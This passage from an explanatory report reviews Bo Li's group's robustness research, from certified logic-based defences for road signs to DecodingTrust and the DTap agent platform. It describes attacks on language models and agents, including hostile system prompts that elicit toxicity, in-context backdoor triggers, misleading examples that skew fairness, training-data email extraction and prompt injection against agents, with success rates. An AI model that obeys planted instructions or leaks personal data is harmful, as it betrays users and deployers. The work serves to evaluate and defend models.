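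These are large gains, but Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify the text classifiers, so they assumed the limits of 0.5 and 0.9 instead of proving them. The guarantee covers the reasoning but not how much an attacker could do by editing the words. The team reports similar benefits on PrimateNet, a set of primate photographs from ImageNet, and on three other image datasets.

The final version acknowledges NSF CNS 2046726, another NSF grant, C3 AI and the Sloan Foundation. The first version went online in February 2020, so this project, like RAB, began more than a year before the award. The university's announcement probably refers to this pipeline, since the student it names, Yang, is a first author of this paper and not an author of KEMLP.

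### More rules, less computation

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation needed for the reasoning step by replacing the exact calculation with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the links of a graph. Each prediction is a node, and each rule supplies links between nodes. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rules instead of exponentially with the number of predictions. Training alternates between adjusting the neural network to approximate the Markov logic network and adjusting the weights of the rules.

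CARE also certifies differently, by treating the sensors and the reasoning as one large classifier and applying randomized smoothing to the whole. The certificate covers the output of the system as it runs, so approximations in the reasoning don't weaken it. But because of those approximations, the output isn't guaranteed to obey the rules exactly.

Zhang and colleagues compared CARE with the best earlier certified defences on four tasks:

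| Task | Knowledge in the rules | Limit on the attack | Best earlier defence | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | Attributes and family relationships | Distance of 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Images of words | Position of letters in known words | Distance of 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | Shape and content | Distance of 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | Typical traces of safe and harmful files | 7 altered features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

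Road signs, the example that motivated the award, gained the least, probably because the rules add less there. The letters of a known word constrain one another tightly, and an animal has many attributes that separate sensors can check. A road sign has a border and a symbol, and a good classifier already uses both. Zhang and colleagues report that adding more models without rules doesn't work as well, which suggests that the knowledge matters as well as the number of networks.

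CARE also reduced the need to write rules by hand. KEMLP used 24 handwritten rules and covered only 12 of the dataset's 43 sign types, because covering the rest would have taken too much engineering. To classify animals, CARE took its rules from existing attribute labels and from WordNet, a database of relationships between words. This still requires someone to have recorded the knowledge, and few security problems have such a database.

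The second aim promises explanations, and a violated rule gives a reason that people can read, such as that a supposed stop sign has no octagon. Zhang and colleagues present case studies of this kind. This is a reasonable start, but a rule can only explain errors that its author thought of.

### From road signs to driving

Yang's 2025 thesis, for which Li chaired the committee, covers the Sensing-Reasoning pipeline and also studies when an attack on one network fools another. It traces this to how similar the networks' gradients are and how smooth the models are, and uses the finding to train groups of networks that are less likely to fail together. KEMLP's theorem needs detectors like these, but the thesis applies the method to ordinary ensembles, not to knowledge rules.

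Li's group has since used such rules with larger models. SafeAuto, from 2025, turns traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, into weighted logic and uses them to check the actions a driving model proposes. R2-Guard, from 2024, uses similar logic to link the scores that a filter for language models gives to different kinds of harmful content. The evidence for both comes from benchmark tests rather than certificates.

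So the third aim, guarantees in real applications such as driving, has been only partly met. The PDF results come closest, since a real attacker might alter a limited number of features. For driving, the certificates apply to small changes in small, cropped photographs. The largest radius in the road-sign tests was 1, which is too small to cover a typical sticker. KEMLP was tested against stickers, but without a certificate and only in digital form, with no changes in viewpoint or surroundings.

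## How did the work reach language models, and what did DecodingTrust find?

Li's 2021 aims did not mention language models, but the CAREER grant appears to have helped pay for the group's best-known work on them. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, behaved under ordinary and hostile conditions. The acknowledgements describe the work as "partially supported" by NSF grant 2046726, two other NSF grants, DARPA, NASA, a Sloan fellowship, Amazon and eBay. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of the nineteen authors, lists further grants, so the CAREER award was one of many sources of funding.

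### From images to text

The group had moved from images to text two years earlier with AdvGLUE, a harder version of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five of these tasks. Some attacks swap in synonyms or misspell a word, for example changing "foolish" to "fo01ish". Others rephrase the sentence or add irrelevant text. The paper's funding statement includes the same NSF grant.

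Changing even one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the AdvGLUE team discarded word-level attacks that altered more than 15% of the words and paid people to check the remaining examples. About 90% of the automatically generated examples were useless because they changed the meaning or misled the human readers too. Earlier studies that skipped this check probably made models look less robust than they were.

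The final test set has 4,978 examples. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Because the team kept only automatic attacks that worked on several other models, the drop shows how badly a determined attacker could hurt the model and shouldn't be read as its failure rate in normal use.

### Eight perspectives

AdvGLUE tested one property of models that mostly sorted text into categories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write freely and follow instructions, which gave them more ways to fail. DecodingTrust covers eight "perspectives" and tests each in several ways. Some tests use ordinary prompts, while others add a hostile system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a hostile user message, or misleading examples. Because OpenAI kept updating its models, the team tested fixed versions of GPT-3.5 from 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 from 14 March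 2023.

The table gives overall scores out of 100, where higher is better. The team later added Llama 2, a small open model from Meta.

| Perspective | What the tests look for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Abusive language when continuing a text | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with stereotypes about 24 groups | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | Errors on AdvGLUE and newer text attacks | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
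| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors on odd styles, such as Shakespearean English, and on recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Misleading examples | Errors copied from examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | Leaks from training data or from earlier in a conversation | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise immoral acts | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | Different predictions for different groups | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

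GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on only two of the eight. That doesn't contradict the team's view that GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy of the two on standard tests, because most of these scores average ordinary and hostile conditions. (The paper also names GPT-4 as the best model on misleading examples, but its own figures put GPT-3.5 ahead.)

Llama 2's perfect fairness score may not reflect good predictions, because the score measures the gap between groups. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 100, even if that answer were useless. Three of the other small open models also scored 100. The team acknowledges that a model can score high on fairness and still predict poorly.

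### Toxicity, fairness and privacy up close

To test toxicity, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a text and asked it to continue. They collected 25 continuations of every prompt and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. A prompt counted against the model if at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

With a normal system prompt, this happened on 0.3% of 1,200 harmless prompts for GPT-4 and 1.2% for GPT-3.5. The rate was 31% for GPT-3, an older model that lacked the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Hostile instructions in both the system prompt and the user's message raised the rate to 100% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-3.5.

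The 100% means that every prompt drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not that every continuation was toxic. A model that produced toxic text one time in five would be expected to score 99.6%. The measure can't distinguish the two models at this level, but other results do. The worst of the 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also more toxic in a second experiment with 33 hostile system prompts, where the team took only one continuation each time.

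The fairness test required no hostile instructions. The team turned records from Adult, a standard dataset about people's work, education and income, into short descriptions. It then asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The measure is

|P(predicted high earner, given a man) − P(predicted high earner, given a woman)|.

In the 200 test cases, men and women were equally likely to be high earners, so a perfect model would have had a gap of zero. Each prompt also contained 32 solved examples. When these were balanced in the same way, GPT-4's gap was 0.10. When every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was, its gap rose to 0.28, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.033 to 0.12.

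These figures are rough because they come from only 200 cases. If half the cases were women, the margin of error on each gap could be as large as 0.14. The effect also appeared only with the most skewed examples. When the examples were skewed half as much, GPT-4's gap was 0.11. Still, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72% with the balanced examples to 79% with the most skewed ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the unfair prompt.

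To test privacy, the team used emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, which are public and often end up in training data. It gave the models the names of about 3,300 people with addresses outside Enron and asked for each person's address. When the prompt included five other people's addresses at the same domain (the part after the @), GPT-4 got 48% right. When the five addresses came from other domains, it got at most 0.43% right.

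Wang, Chen and colleagues treat a correct address as a leak from the training data, but some were probably guesses. Once a model has the domain, it can often work out an address from a person's name and the pattern in the examples. Asking about people at the same domains whose addresses were never online would show how much guesswork contributes. In another version of the test, the models had to continue the text that came before an address in the original email. GPT-3.5 recovered up to 5.2% of addresses this way and GPT-4 up to 4.0%. These rates are much lower, but they are better evidence of memorisation because they are harder to explain as guessing.

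### Why was GPT-4 easier to mislead?

DecodingTrust's main conclusion is that GPT-4 was usually safer than GPT-3.5 by default but easier to mislead, "potentially" because it followed instructions more precisely. Li was less guarded in interviews. She told the University of Chicago that GPT-4 immediately follows malicious content in its instructions, "so it's easier to trick." In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), she listed the finding that "GPT-4 is more vulnerable than GPT-3.5" without limiting it to misleading prompts.

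GPT-4 was fairly consistently more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. Compared with milder hostile system prompts, those that targeted particular groups raised GPT-4's agreement with stereotypes by 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-3.5's by 0.346. The group also adapted the backdoor to language models by planting the trigger in a prompt's examples instead of the training data. In one setup that used a sentence as the trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 and 22% against GPT-3.5.

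GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than GPT-4. The researchers tried five hostile prompts on two sets of moral questions, which gives ten comparisons. GPT-4 shifted further towards accepting immoral acts in seven, and GPT-3.5 did in three. One prompt made GPT-4 better at spotting immoral acts, by 19 percentage points. GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at protecting personal details a user mentioned earlier in a conversation.

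The proposed cause is less certain than the pattern. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in size and training as well as in how well it followed instructions, and comparing the two models can't show which difference was responsible. Instruction-following also doesn't explain the fairness result, since nobody told the model to treat women differently. A tendency to copy patterns fits that result better.

A proper test would start from one base model and train several versions that differ only in how much they are trained to follow instructions. Researchers would use harmless tasks to confirm that the versions differ in this skill, then run the hostile tests on all of them. If the explanation is right, the version that follows instructions best should be the easiest to mislead. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of safety training would show whether that training can prevent this effect.

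Later studies offer indirect evidence on parts of this. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compares Qwen3 models on passages with conflicting instructions hidden in them. In one test, the smallest model abandoned its task to follow the hidden instruction 26% of the time, a medium one 74% and the largest 95%. The smallest stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction, as the DecodingTrust explanation would predict. But size changes many abilities at once, and *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that neither size nor skill at following instructions reliably corresponded to resistance to planted instructions.

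Whether a larger model is easier to mislead can also depend on the kind of deception. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) found that larger models were better at resisting false information in a prompt but generally more likely to give a wrong answer when told to.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which of two conflicting instructions should prevail. A model can be good at the first but bad at the second. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts and made it substantially more robust, including to attacks it had not seen, with only a minor loss of ability. So a model can follow instructions well and still be hard to mislead. However, this training would not necessarily have helped in the DecodingTrust toxicity test, because the hostile text was in the system prompt, which normally outranks the user. A model that ranked its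 instructions correctly might still have obeyed it.

### How far the results reach

Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI did not publish its training data, so they could only guess which inputs were unfamiliar to the models and could not explain why a model failed. Toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness are partly matters of judgment, and the team left it to later research to test how well its measures match people's views. The team also warned that its results for two models from March 2023, now a historical record, might not hold for later versions.

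Most tests involved one or two turns of conversation, so they could not detect a model that gives way after long persuasion. The fairness test and the hostile ethics tests each used only 200 examples per dataset. The toxicity figures depend on Perspective API, whose ratings generally match those of human readers but have known flaws and may be biased against some groups.

DecodingTrust's scores do not provide guarantees like those of the certificates discussed earlier. The paper calls for mathematical verification of language models, perhaps one function at a time, and for safeguards that use outside knowledge and logic. The group had already tried both approaches on images.

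Microsoft, which employed one of the authors and sold products built on GPT models, responded in *DecodingTrust*, a Microsoft Research blog post about the paper. The company said its product groups had confirmed that the weaknesses did not affect "current customer-facing services", partly because finished products add protections. That is plausible, since the researchers tested the models directly and not through a product. But the post gives no test results, and the assurance covered only Microsoft's services at the time. The researchers also shared their findings with OpenAI, which noted the potential weaknesses in its documentation for the models.

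### Reception and later evaluations

DecodingTrust won an outstanding paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The project's website, *Comprehensive Assessment of Trustworthiness in GPT Models*, also lists a 2024 award from the US National Security Agency for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity. In *From Interpretability to Control*, a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe DecodingTrust as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models, but criticise it for listing aspects of trustworthiness without working out how they trade off against one another.

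Li's group extended the approach to models that handle both images and text. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators and models that answer questions about pictures from six perspectives: safety, hallucination (making things up), fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and unfamiliar inputs. No model was best on all six. None reached an average of 50% on the hallucination tests, though the team had chosen questions because they were hard for three other models.

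The privacy results are more striking because they involve ordinary photographs. GPT-4o identified the correct country for 98% of recent street scenes, the correct city for 60% and the correct ZIP code for 27%, and the models rarely refused to try. GPT-4o was more robust to adversarial images than the older GPT-4V, but it produced harmful content in 8.9% of the safety tests, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4V. The paper's acknowledgements list NSF grant 2046726 and Virtue AI, Li's company.

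In her AIhub interview, Li said she planned to test AI agents, which use software and take actions instead of only answering. That plan led to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which includes more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks and the rest check whether the agent can do ordinary work. The platform fixes two weaknesses of the 2023 evaluation by having agents work through many steps and by judging an attack by its outcome, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through, rather than by the agent's wording.

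Attacks succeeded against every agent the team tested. In the headline results, the attack success rate was about 25% for Claude Code, the most robust agent. It reached 55.7% for agents built with Google's toolkit when a third party planted the attack, and 59.6% for OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the user was the attacker. The team had refined the attacks on another agent until they worked, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use.

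The agent paper also cites grant 2046726. The CAREER award could have covered only part of the cost, since the team spent $120,000 on model access alone, more than the award's yearly average. The project also took over 16,000 hours of expert work. Virtue AI, which the paper lists first among Li's affiliations, also funded the work.

By 2026, researchers had grown more sceptical of fixed tests like the original DecodingTrust, because published questions can end up in models' training data and scores bunch together near the top. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) wanted an established benchmark to compare with freshly generated questions. They rejected DecodingTrust because its results included no models from after 2024. They chose aiXamine instead and found that its safety ranking of models had almost no relation to the ranking on fresh questions (a correlation of −0.016, where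 1 would mean the same order).

Seven of the nine aiXamine safety tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two measured whether its output contains harmful language. With only the first seven, the correlation rose to 0.670, so mixing the two kinds of test had lowered it more than old questions had. DecodingTrust's overall scores could have a similar problem because they also average different things, which makes the separate results more informative than the totals. The privacy score, for instance, combines a model's memorisation of email addresses with its understanding of phrases such as "in confidence".

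*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, treats fresh questions as a partial remedy because they cost more to maintain and are harder to standardise. In 2023, the DecodingTrust team planned to keep newly generated prompts private so that developers could not train on them. But outsiders can't check private prompts, so the survey suggests combining hidden, regularly replaced questions with a stable set and periodic checks by people.
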